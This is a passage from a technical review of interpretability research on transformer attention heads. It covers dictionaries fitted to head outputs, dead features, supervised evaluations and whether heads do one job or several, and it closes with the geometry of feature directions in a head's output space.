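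Wang and colleagues also measured how many of these directions the model needs. They set the layer's attention output to zero, then restored it one direction at a time, starting with the largest singular value. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring 39.1 percent of the dimensions recovered more than 99 percent of the loss. The same recovery took 95.3 percent of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9 percent for the residual stream.

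This is another case where variance is a poor guide to behaviour, since attention outputs vary in many directions that hardly affect the average loss. A dictionary could therefore ignore most of the layer's dimensions and still preserve nearly all of its average effect. However, the experiment kept every value along the restored directions, so it doesn't show that a few active features per token can reproduce those values.

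### Two explanations for the low rank

The February 2026 preprint of the study attributes the low rank largely to the output matrix. A layer's output varies little in a direction either because the joined head outputs vary little there or because the matrix shrinks their variation. Wang and colleagues separated these two factors for each direction. The strongest directions followed the variation in the head outputs, but the drop in the weakest ones came mainly from the matrix. The preprint mentions overlap between heads only as a possible, intuitive reason for this.

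In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Wang and colleagues state more firmly that the low rank "arises from overlap among the output subspaces of different attention heads". The two accounts are compatible, because overlap between heads is one way, though not the only way, for the joined matrix to shrink some directions.

If two heads each write along one direction in a two-dimensional stream, and those directions have length one and are 20 degrees apart, the joined matrix has singular values of 1.39 and 0.25. The second value is small because the heads write in nearly the same direction, so little reaches the perpendicular one. The singular values would be the same if the directions were at right angles, with no overlap, but had lengths of 1.39 and 0.25. The factor contributed by the output matrix therefore can't show by itself whether the directions overlap or differ in length.

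The cause of the layer's low rank matters for a dictionary fitted to one head. If overlap between heads is the only cause, each head may use all of its own dimensions, and the layer's low rank doesn't indicate how hard the head is to describe. If the matrix shrinks some directions within each head, the head's writes also have a low effective rank.

There is some evidence for overlap in how Wang and colleagues set the starting weights for Lorsa, the method that replaces heads with smaller units. They gave the units for each original head a subspace as large as the head dimension. They explain that each head's inputs and outputs have an active subspace of nearly that size, and that larger or smaller subspaces did not improve results. But they give no effective ranks for individual heads, so the claim is hard to assess.

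### Dead features

Wang and colleagues found many more dead features (inactive over 10 million tokens) in dictionaries for attention outputs than in those for the residual stream. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features per dictionary and 64 active at a time.

| Layer | Attention: effective rank | Attention: dead | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
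| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

A plausible mechanism is that the initial feature directions are random, so most of their length lies outside the directions in which attention outputs vary much. Such a feature matches the data poorly, so in a TopK dictionary it rarely gets into the top $k$. When it is outside the top $k$, the reconstruction error gives it no update that could turn it towards the data.

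Effective rank can't be the only cause of dead features. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank in layers 15 and 23, but the proportions of dead features differ by a factor of almost 100. The dictionary's settings also matter. For attention in layer 15, the proportion fell from 80 percent with 32 active features to 26 percent with 128. Wang and colleagues at one point call low rank a "root cause" of dead features, but they write in their discussion that the causal mechanism is unresolved.

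Their remedy is better evidence than the correlation. They compute the directions in which the outputs vary most, collect the top 768 as the columns of a matrix $V$, and project the random starting directions onto them:

$$W_D \leftarrow W_D V V^\top, \qquad W_E = W_D^\top .$$

Here each row of $W_D$ is a feature's direction, and the encoder starts with the same weights as the decoder. The features can leave this subspace during training. With 50 active features, the number of dead features fell from 16,144 to 4. Starting in a smaller random subspace made the results worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right directions.

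In a dictionary with a million features, the new starting point alone still left many features dead. Wang and colleagues also replaced the usual optimiser, Adam, with SparseAdam. Adam keeps a running average of past updates even for inactive features, which can push a feature too far when it next activates. SparseAdam updates a feature and its running average only when the feature is active. Together, the two changes cut the share of dead features from 87 percent to below 1 percent.

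Reviving dead features improved coverage only slightly. In the dictionary where dead features fell from 16,144 to 4, the reconstruction error fell by only 5 percent, from 0.334 to 0.317, and the damage to the model's loss fell by 6 percent. In layer 7, the new starting point had a lower error than an older method that adds a term to the loss to revive dead features, even though it left 5,308 features dead and the older method left 98. The number of dead features is therefore a better measure of wasted capacity than of how much of the output a dictionary misses.

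The extra features were about as interpretable as the others. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 features from the improved dictionary and 30 of 50 from the ordinary one had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. Neither dictionary had many features in the directions where the layer's output barely varies. Either the signal there is too weak to learn from, or those directions contain only small parts of features that lie mostly elsewhere.

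### What this means for a single head

The layer results don't carry over directly to individual heads. A layer that uses 60 percent of its dimensions could consist of heads that each use 100 percent of theirs and overlap. In that case, random directions would not miss the data in a dictionary fitted to $z$, because every direction in the head's own space would be active. The problem would be worse for a dictionary fitted to the head's writes, because a head can write to only a small part of the stream. The natural remedy would be to start all of that dictionary's features inside the head's write subspace.

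Dead features still appear when the dictionary reads only one head. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) fitted dictionaries of 8,192 features to the queries, keys, values and outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 small. Depending on the location, between 20 and 90 percent of the features were dead, counting any feature active less than once per million vectors as dead. Overlap between heads can't explain these dead features. One possible reason is that the dictionaries were large, with 128 features per dimension compared with 8 in the table for Llama.

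Most of these single-head dictionaries had between 2 and 12 features active at once and recovered 40 to 90 percent of the loss on web text, measured against a baseline of the head's average output. That baseline is stricter than an output of zero, but the percentages don't show how large the differences in loss were.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Makelov and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on average loss. They used the indirect-object task because earlier work had shown which facts the relevant heads carry: the indirect object (such as Mary), the subject (such as John), and which of them comes first. This let them build a dictionary without any training.

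For each possible value of each fact, the feature is the difference between two averages. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary", for example, is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \text{average of } z \text{ over prompts with that indirect object} \;-\; \bar z ,$$

and the reconstruction of any output is the overall average plus three features:

$$\hat z = \bar z + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}} .$$

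A supervised dictionary shows what a good dictionary could achieve on the task. If three fixed vectors preserve the model's behaviour and a sparse autoencoder doesn't, the autoencoder fails to capture something that a sparse description could have captured.

The test for sufficiency replaces the original vectors with their reconstructions and measures how much of the gap between the two names' scores remains. In the intact model, that gap is about 3.3. The test for necessity removes the reconstruction and keeps what the dictionary missed, by feeding the model $\bar z + (z - \hat z)$. If the dictionary captured everything relevant, the model should do no better than with $\bar z$ alone. For example, if the gap is 0.5 with $\bar z$ alone but 1.9 with the missed part added, the missed part restores half of the lost gap, and the necessity score is 1 − (1.9 − 0.5)/(3.3 − 0.5), or 50 percent.

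A third test measures whether the dictionary allows precise control. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts the feature for Mary and adds the one for Anna. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it would with the real vectors from a prompt about Anna. A sparse autoencoder may not have one feature per name, so Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which few features to swap. They also recorded how much of the reconstruction each edit replaced, since an edit that replaced nearly all of it would succeed trivially.

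The supervised dictionaries did well on all these tests, and their edits agreed with the real replacements more than 80 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders trained only on prompts from the task were clearly worse but still usable. Swapping 2 to 6 of their features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object.

Autoencoders trained on web text did much worse. Edits often had to change 32 or more of their features to have a noticeable effect, and some edits replaced almost the whole reconstruction. These autoencoders gave about as much control as ones trained for the task with their feature directions fixed at random. Web-text autoencoders with fewer active features generally did better on the task, even when they recovered less of the loss on ordinary text. A researcher choosing a dictionary by loss recovered could therefore pick the wrong one for this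 task.

Yet the dictionaries from web text did contain recognisable content. In the output of one name mover head, Makelov and colleagues found a feature for a single name and another for a group of 23 names. They suggest that their autoencoders represent many names through small, overlapping groups. This makes known content harder to find, because a name can be in the dictionary without having its own feature.

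These results date from 2024 and use an early kind of autoencoder with an L1 penalty. In a revised version of the paper under the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added newer kinds, including TopK with three active features. The best of these, when trained on the task, were competitive with the supervised dictionaries, even when an edit could swap only two features. So the earlier failures came partly from the training method. Even the older kind did well on the task of completing a year with a larger number. Swapping two features in the outputs of seven heads gave the right prediction 90 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent without an edit.

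The successful dictionaries in the newer results were trained on text in which the same few facts accounted for most of the variation, so these results don't show that a general-purpose dictionary would account for a head's output equally well. In a small model trained on children's stories, Makelov and colleagues tried TopK dictionaries trained on the model's full training text, but for the residual stream rather than individual heads. Swapping up to eight of these features did not match the effect of swapping the supervised features.

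### Occlusion and over-splitting

The autoencoders missed most of the subject names in one name mover head (10.0), even though the head's query vector contains both the subject and the indirect object, and removing either changes the gap between the names' scores by about 0.5. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, they found features for at most 10 percent of the subject names, compared with up to 85 percent of the indirect-object names. Makelov and colleagues counted a name as found if a feature's activations matched it reasonably well, allowing some false alarms and misses. They call the failure to learn the subject features "feature occlusion."

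The likely reason is that the supervised dictionary's feature vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects. Squared error magnifies such differences, so a vector that is 10 percent longer adds 21 percent more error when the dictionary leaves it out. To test this, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object features from the data before training. As the fraction grew, the autoencoders found fewer indirect objects and more subjects. A toy model made of random vectors with similar lengths reproduced the effect, although the effect weakened when the researchers accepted looser matches.

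Occlusion explains how a dictionary can explain much of the variance and still miss something the model uses. The researchers observed it in a head's query, which determines where the head attends, and not in the head's output. Occlusion could also occur in outputs, since the same training objective applies to them, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

Over-splitting is almost the opposite problem. The order of the two names has only two possible values, but the autoencoders for the same query vector divided it among ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common except the order of the names. The features were more alike across random seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so overfitting alone does not explain the splitting.

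A second toy model suggests why more features can be worth having. Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin, each 2 from the origin. A dictionary with 1,000 suitably scaled random features achieved a lower training loss than the ideal description, which uses one feature per cloud, at every penalty they tried. The centre contributes a squared length of 4 to each point and the random scatter contributes 100 on average, so describing the scatter reduces the loss more than identifying the cloud does.

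Over-splitting can make coverage look worse than it is. A search for a single feature that represents the order of the names would fail, even if the ten features together preserved that information perfectly. The tests for control therefore let several features change at once.

### What would settle the question for one head

Wang and colleagues measured whole layers. Makelov and colleagues fitted dictionaries to single heads but ran their main tests on groups of heads with the same role, because the effects were stronger. A convincing test for one head would involve training a dictionary on ordinary text, then applying all three measures to that same dictionary.

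Reports of variance should give the effective rank of the head's writes and the share of their variance that the dictionary misses. Measuring variance in the writes rather than in $z$ avoids the arbitrary scaling of $z$, and the effective rank would show whether the head uses all of its dimensions.

The test of behaviour should concentrate on tokens where the head matters. One could replace the head's write with its average and select the 1 percent of tokens where the model's predictions change most. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a suitable measure of this change because it is never negative and it compares the full sets of predicted probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token came next. If the divergence on these tokens is 0.40 with the average write and 0.04 with the reconstruction, the dictionary preserves 90 percent of the head's effect, and the score is based on a difference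 of 0.36 instead of 0.005.

The necessity test should use the same tokens. If adding the part the dictionary missed to the average write gives a divergence of 0.38, that part contributes almost nothing on its own. If the divergence is 0.15, the dictionary has left out something the model can use, even though the reconstruction scored 90 percent. Repeating both tests with the outputs of later heads held fixed would show whether backup heads are compensating for what was removed.

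For heads with a known function, supervised features would also let researchers check for specific content, and a dictionary of random directions would show how much of the score comes from having many features to choose from. Most heads have no known function, so researchers would have to rely on variance and behaviour. The necessity test is especially useful for these heads because it can show that something is missing before anyone knows what it is.

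## Whether a head writes one kind of content or several

A dictionary could account for everything a head writes without showing whether the features belong to one job or several. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs in different contexts, and monosemantic if it does only one. A single description can cover a monosemantic head's whole dictionary, but it would leave out part of what a polysemantic head writes. Partly for this reason, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the field for classifying heads under discrete names.

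### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their layer dictionaries to look at all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten features with the highest weight-based score, which measures how much of a feature's direction lies in that head's slice. One team member then read through the ten features and looked for a common theme.

The themes changed with depth. In layers 0 to 3, most features concerned single tokens or pairs of tokens. Six of the ten features for head 0.1, for example, were variants of "of". From layer 4 on, the features became more abstract. Head 7.9 had features for phrases that give reasons, such as "because" and "for which", and the features of head 9.2 covered subjects such as death, discrimination and safety. Layer 10 still had some complex content, including counterfactuals, but the last layer mostly made grammatical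 adjustments and completed common pairs of tokens. Layers 5 and 6 were hard to interpret, except for their induction heads.

The team sorted the heads by how well their ten features fitted together:

| The ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The paper counts every head outside the first row as polysemantic, which gives its figure of at least 90 percent. If heads with only one or two stray features are not counted, the figure falls to 85 percent, and only 82 percent of heads had features in more than two groups. The team's forum post about the survey drops the decimals, giving 9 and 5 percent for the first two rows.

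### What ten features can show

Examining ten features can't prove that a head has only one job. Most of the layer dictionaries had about 2,000 features per head, counting each feature as belonging to only one head. If a tenth of a head's features served a second job, ten features drawn at random would include none of them 35 percent of the time. If a twentieth did, the figure would be 60 percent. The ten features were also picked by score rather than at random, which could favour one job over another. Ranking by score selects features that depend mainly on one head, so it misses content that several heads write together.

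For these reasons, Kissane and colleagues treat the 14 heads only as candidates and describe their count of polysemantic heads as a lower bound. But the count could also be too high. An unrelated feature might be a dictionary error, or the score might have assigned it to the wrong head. The reader could also have missed a more abstract pattern, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 track the subject of the text and raise the probability of related words. The reader classified this head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say that one could also call it a general "context" head.

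The researchers checked one head, 10.2, without using the dictionary. Its top features suggested that it performs two tasks: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completing web addresses with plausible strings of characters. They built a set of artificial prompts for each task, deleted the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and measured how much the model's loss rose. On both tasks, the loss rose most when they deleted 10.2.

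This is good evidence that 10.2 contributes to both tasks, but it doesn't show that the head writes different content for each, because deleting a head removes everything it writes. It is also a single case, and the researchers say in the forum post that similar checks on other heads gave messier results. Their first descriptions were often too broad, such as "succession" for a head that only handled succession between integers. Descriptions can also be too narrow, so the number of jobs they counted depended on how general they made the descriptions.

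### Looking at both circuits of a head

The survey inferred each head's roles mainly from what the head wrote. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to also examine where a head attends. They named heads by their roles on the prompt they studied, but didn't expect these to be the heads' only roles on a broader range of text.

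Luger, Kamath and colleagues followed this up in *HeadVis* (2026) with an interactive tool for examining one head over a large body of text. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model. The tool displays the head's attention patterns and breaks its QK and OV circuits into features of the residual stream.

For the QK circuit, they write the vectors at the current token $i$ and the source token $j$ as sums of features. The attention score before the softmax then becomes a sum over pairs:

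$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\,\big(d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n\big) + \dots$$

The dots stand for the terms that involve biases or parts of the vectors that the dictionary didn't reconstruct. The largest terms show which property of the current token matched which property of the source. This explains a score but not the whole attention pattern, because the softmax makes each source token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores.

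OV attribution does something similar for the write. It pairs features at the source token with features at the current token that the write could contribute to. Kamath and colleagues give such a pair the value

$$A_{ij}\, f_m(x_j)\, g_n(x_i)\,\big(d_n^\top W_O W_V\, d_m\big),$$

where $g_n$ is the activation of the receiving feature in the next layer. The value is large if the head attends strongly to the source, both features are active, and the OV circuit turns the direction of one into something close to the direction of the other.

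Luger and colleagues took their features from a crosscoder (a dictionary fitted to several layers at once) with 10 million entries. The crosscoder describes the residual stream rather than the head's own output, so the attribution leaves out any part of that output that matches no feature.

One example is a head that performs a loose kind of induction. In a poem, this head attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction can't explain this, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before. QK attribution paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution paired a feature for the current token being a line break with one that raises the probability of a line break next, exactly as in ordinary induction. So the head matches on rhyme instead of identical tokens, but then copies the token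 it attends to. Other heads of this kind matched words across languages, antonyms, or "aunt" with "uncle".

### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work at Anthropic had identified an early-layer head that helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also often attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined.

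To check whether the three behaviours differ within the head itself, Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens where the head wrote most strongly. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the queries, the keys and the writes (each write is the contribution from a single source token). In all three sets, the behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few directions. They labelled the examples by fixed rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the PCA.

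They are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, though they regard PCA as a way to find hypotheses rather than test them. The source token for a year is always "1", and the source token for a line break is always another line break. A head that copied everything in the same way would also write different vectors for those two tokens, so clusters in the writes show that the content differs, but not that the head processes it differently. Selecting strong writes could also hide behaviours in which the head writes weakly.

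Recognising a behaviour is also easier than describing it correctly. The attention patterns and QK attributions both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The first description is right for 987 of the 1,000 years, but the 13 it gets wrong are probably much more common in the training text than most of the others.

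### A head that may have one general job

Kamath and colleagues found heads that help Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. When the model is asked which of three years World War II ended in, a "correct answer" feature is active at 1945. These heads attend to that option and copy its letter, "B". Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's answer.

When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. PCA didn't help, because the queries, keys and writes each formed one continuous cloud. The attributions were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the OV circuit did the same thing, copying content stored at the source token. The QK circuit matched features for content the model had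 marked as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce such content.

The three examples used entirely different features, so the head could have been doing three jobs that merely looked alike. To test this, the researchers multiplied the direction of the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave a similar result. For two features $m$ and $n$, the comparison is

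$$\cos\big(W_K d_m,\; W_K d_n\big) \quad\text{against}\quad \cos\big(d_m,\; d_n\big).$$

For example, a key matrix that adds two coordinates gives the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same key, 1, so the head can't tell them apart. Something similar happened in the real head. After multiplication by the key matrix, the features most similar to "correct answer" were also about relevant content of some kind, although they were almost perpendicular in the residual stream. The query side gave the same result. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a feature for years were all about years.

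This comparison is better evidence than the shape of the clouds, because it shows whether the head uses the same weights for different cases. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and their description of the head is too vague to check against new ones. With a precise description, they or a language model could search the whole dataset for examples that don't fit.

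If this guess is right, the survey of GPT-2 small may have classified some of these heads as polysemantic. A head that copies whatever is relevant writes letters in one context and names in another. A dictionary fitted to its output would list those letters and names as separate features, and ten of them might have nothing obvious in common. The reader in the survey did recognise some copying heads as having one job, such as 8.1, which copies prepositions, but that was easy to see because the copied words were all of one type.

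### A head that researchers only partly understand

The last case is a head in the middle layers that attends mostly between places, people and teams. It connected poorly matched things, although Luger and colleagues first expected it to connect things that belong together. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

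They tested this with 185 sentences, each of which named five cities and said they were all in the same country, although one wasn't. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. They called this effect same-set suppression.

The head works through its query and key matrices, which turn a positive similarity between a country and its own cities into a negative one. In the residual stream, the similarity was 0.17. With the average over countries subtracted, a country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere.

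On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some strong examples didn't involve places, and in others all the places came from one region, with none out of place. In one puzzling example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below 0.87, so something about "Ivory Coast" in particular must have contributed too.

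The researchers conclude that they have isolated part of what this head does with places. Their evidence also covers only where the head attends, not what it writes once it has found the item that doesn't belong, so it doesn't show whether the head writes one kind of content or several.

### How general a description may be

Much of the disagreement over how many jobs a head has comes from differences in how general a description researchers allow. The line-width head could be said to have two behaviours instead of three, because connecting "776" to "1" and connecting "ability" to "interpret" could both count as joining the pieces of something the tokenizer split. Under narrower descriptions, an induction head could be said to have a separate job for every token it copies. A description as general as "moves useful information from earlier tokens" fits almost every head, but it is almost useless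 for predicting what any of them will do.

Researchers can limit this freedom by requiring a description to predict where the head attends and what it writes in new text. They can also ask which cases use the same weights, as Luger and colleagues did with the key matrix. By that standard, the answer-selection head looks more unified than the line-width head. But similarity between keys is a matter of degree, so researchers would still have to choose a threshold.

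The answer can also differ between the OV and QK circuits. In the rhyming induction head and the answer-selection head, the OV circuit copies, and most of the variety is in how the QK circuit chooses a source. Each head would therefore have one job if we counted OV operations, but many if we counted QK matches. We would also get many if we counted the kinds of content written, because a copied name and a copied letter are different content.

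Some OV circuits transform what they read instead of copying it. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that help Haiku judge statements such as "The color of a banana is yellow". One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and the other when they don't. The first group's OV circuits turn banana features into features for a plausible property, and the second group's turn them into features for a discordant statement. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23.

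Each group of heads seems to write much the same judgement about topics as different as bananas and arithmetic. A dictionary of a head's writes could therefore make these heads look more unified than their attention patterns do, but it would make the answer-selection head look less unified.

General-purpose heads may also exist in other models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that changing the attention of certain heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 improved translation for several unrelated grammatical phenomena and more than one language pair. The paper suggests that each head's writes share some component across the tasks, but it infers this from the better translations and leaves a closer examination of the writes to future work.

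### Splitting a head into parts

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a head is polysemantic. For the line-width head, researchers would look for the weights of three new attention heads, each responsible for one behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. In symbols, with $b$ running over the three behaviours, the parts should satisfy

$$\sum_{b=1}^{3} W_O^{b}\, z_i^{b} \;\approx\; W_O\, z_i .$$

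The larger goal would be an automatic procedure for splitting any head into its units. The researchers expect the line-width head to split into three units and the answer-selection head to remain a single unit that writes in many directions.

When a head is split into parts, requiring only that the parts together reproduce its output isn't enough, because three copies of the head, each writing a third as much, would do that. Each part must also write almost nothing outside its own behaviour. Even a monosemantic copying head could meet both requirements if it were split into a part that copies names and a part that copies everything else.

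Counting the dimensions that the parts need would help rule out such artificial divisions. Suppose a head's QK circuit uses 60 dimensions. If three behaviours each use a different 20, splitting the head into three parts still takes 60 in total. But if the head uses the same 60 dimensions for every topic, splitting it into three topics could take up to 180, which would make the description longer instead of simpler.

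The softmax also makes it difficult to split a head in two. Suppose two behaviours each have a source token with a weight of 4 before the weights are scaled to sum to one, and a harmless token has a weight of 2. The original head gives each source 0.4. Two separate heads, each choosing only between its own source and the harmless token, would give each source 0.67 and write too much. If only one source is present, the original head also gives it 0.67 and the split is exact. The problem should be small for the line-width head, since the current token can't be both a line break and the end of a year. It would be serious for a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another. Luger and colleagues mention this kind of head as a possibility they haven't yet studied.

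The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues partly separates the behaviours within a head. In their small model, the head that attends mainly to the previous token also attends to boundaries in the text, through a different key subcomponent that is important on 16 percent of tokens. The head's attention scores equal a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents plus a small remainder, so the researchers could calculate the attention pattern that one pair would produce alone.

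This separates two reasons for attending, but it doesn't divide the head into two smaller heads, each writing its own content. The layer had only 15 active subcomponents for queries and 48 for keys, compared with 226 for values and 97 for outputs. A single copying job may need many subcomponents, just as it may need many features in a sparse dictionary, so a large number of subcomponents isn't evidence of many jobs.

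A head can also be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron in an MLP layer writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, so it can use different ones for unrelated jobs, and later layers can tell those jobs apart using that head's output alone. A per-head dictionary could then separate the jobs without using other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works this way.

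Heads suitable for the splitting test should now be easier to find in open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the Neuronpedia website had put the tool online for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

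## How written content is laid out in a head's output space

A head in GPT-2 small can separate unrelated jobs by writing in a different direction for each, but in any dictionary with more than 64 features, some feature directions must overlap. The amount of overlap determines how much one can conclude from the similarity of two features. There is evidence that some heads don't use separate directions for different jobs at all.

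### How crowded 64 dimensions are

Take $m$ feature directions of length one in $n$ dimensions, and collect the cosines between them in a table with $m$ rows and columns, called the Gram matrix. Its diagonal consists of ones, so its eigenvalues sum to $m$. At most $n$ of them can differ from zero, so their squares sum to at least $m^2/n$. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared cosines in the table. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries gives

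$$\text{average squared cosine} \;\ge\; \frac{m^2/n - m}{m(m-1)} = \frac{m-n}{n(m-1)} .$$

The largest absolute cosine must be at least the square root of this value, a limit known as the Welch bound. The bound is about 0.12 for 1,024 features in 64 dimensions and about 0.035 for 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, although both dictionaries have 16 features per dimension. Random directions come close to these values on average, but their largest absolute cosines are about 0.55 in 64 dimensions and 0.2 in 768.

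Overlap between feature directions causes interference. In the 64-dimensional dictionary, a feature with an activation of 1 typically shifts a measurement along another feature's direction by about 0.12. With five active features and overlaps of random sign, the typical error is $0.12\sqrt{5}$, or 0.27. The larger dictionary reaches the same error with 60 active features. For a layer dictionary with an L0 of 20, the error is about 0.16, which a single head's dictionary could match only with fewer than two active features. An encoder can do better than this simple measurement because its rows can differ from the feature directions and its bias can suppress weak matches.

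Crowding also changes what counts as a high similarity. Among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, one would expect no pairs with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.3. Among 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions, one would expect about 8,000, so each feature would have roughly 15 such neighbours by chance.

A head's writes to the residual stream have 768 coordinates but lie in at most 64 dimensions, so the stricter 64-dimensional standard for similarity still applies. A layer dictionary can hide how much the features within a head overlap. Suppose each of 12 heads has 1,024 features of its own. In the concatenated vector, features from different heads have a cosine of exactly zero, whatever the heads write. The root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is then only 0.035, even though it is 0.12 within each head.

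### Overlap with a purpose

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish incidental interference, which is a side effect of compression, from structural interference, where the overlap reflects how concepts are related. A model can store "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" in overlapping directions because they rarely occur together. The days of the week may instead share a subspace because their arrangement in it represents their order.

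Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. A feature's share of a dimension is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (d_i\cdot d_j)^2} .$$

Each point of the triangle has a share of 2/3 and each side of the coin has a share of 1/2, so the five shares add up to 3. In the head dictionary with 1,024 features, the average share is at most 1/16.

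Ivanov and colleagues find such groups using the matrix $F = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$, which doesn't depend on the arbitrary order of the features. In the example, its eigenvalue is 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the coin's axis, so its eigenspaces separate the two groups. The method works only if the eigenvalues differ. In a dictionary whose average overlap is as low as the bound allows, all the eigenvalues are equal, so $F$ gives no information about groups. The main results are also about theory and toy models, not dictionaries for real heads.

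Learned dictionaries are probably less even than that. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted 32,000 features to the activations of DINOv2, an image model with 768 dimensions. The features had more pairs with large cosines than random directions do, and they were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as the features for white and black shirts. An autoencoder needs two features for such an axis, but they don't interfere with each other as long as only one is active at a time.

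This dictionary described a whole layer's activations, so it is only indirect evidence about individual heads. Fel and colleagues also required every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which may have made the directions more alike.

### Angles before and after the output matrix

All these cosines depend on where one measures them. If $a$ and $b$ are feature directions in $z$, the head writes along $W_O a$ and $W_O b$. The inner product of the two writes is

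$$(W_O a)^\top (W_O b) = a^\top G\, b, \qquad G = W_O^\top W_O ,$$

so the cosine between them is

$$\frac{a^\top G\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top G\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top G\, b}} .$$

This equals the cosine in $z$ for every pair only if $W_O$ stretches all directions equally. Suppose a head has two dimensions, and its output matrix preserves the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular in $z$, but the matrix maps them to (0.71, 0.07) and (0.71, −0.07), which have a cosine of 0.98 and are about 11 degrees apart. If a matrix stretches one direction $r$ times as much as another, it can give two perpendicular directions a cosine of $(r^2-1)/(r^2+1)$, which is 0.8 for a ratio of only 3. It can also make similar directions perpendicular.

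A claim about what a head writes needs the cosine after the output matrix. Replacing $z$ with $Rz$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, turns the inner product in $z$ into $a^\top R^\top R\, b$. The inner product of the writes stays the same:

$$(W_O R^{-1} R a)^\top (W_O R^{-1} R b) = a^\top G\, b .$$

Researchers can work with the right angles and still use short vectors, by fitting the dictionary to $G^{1/2} z$. These vectors have 64 numbers each, and their errors have the same lengths as the errors in the writes:

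$$\lVert G^{1/2}(z-\hat z)\rVert^2 = \lVert W_O (z-\hat z)\rVert^2 .$$

This also keeps randomly chosen starting directions inside the head's write subspace.

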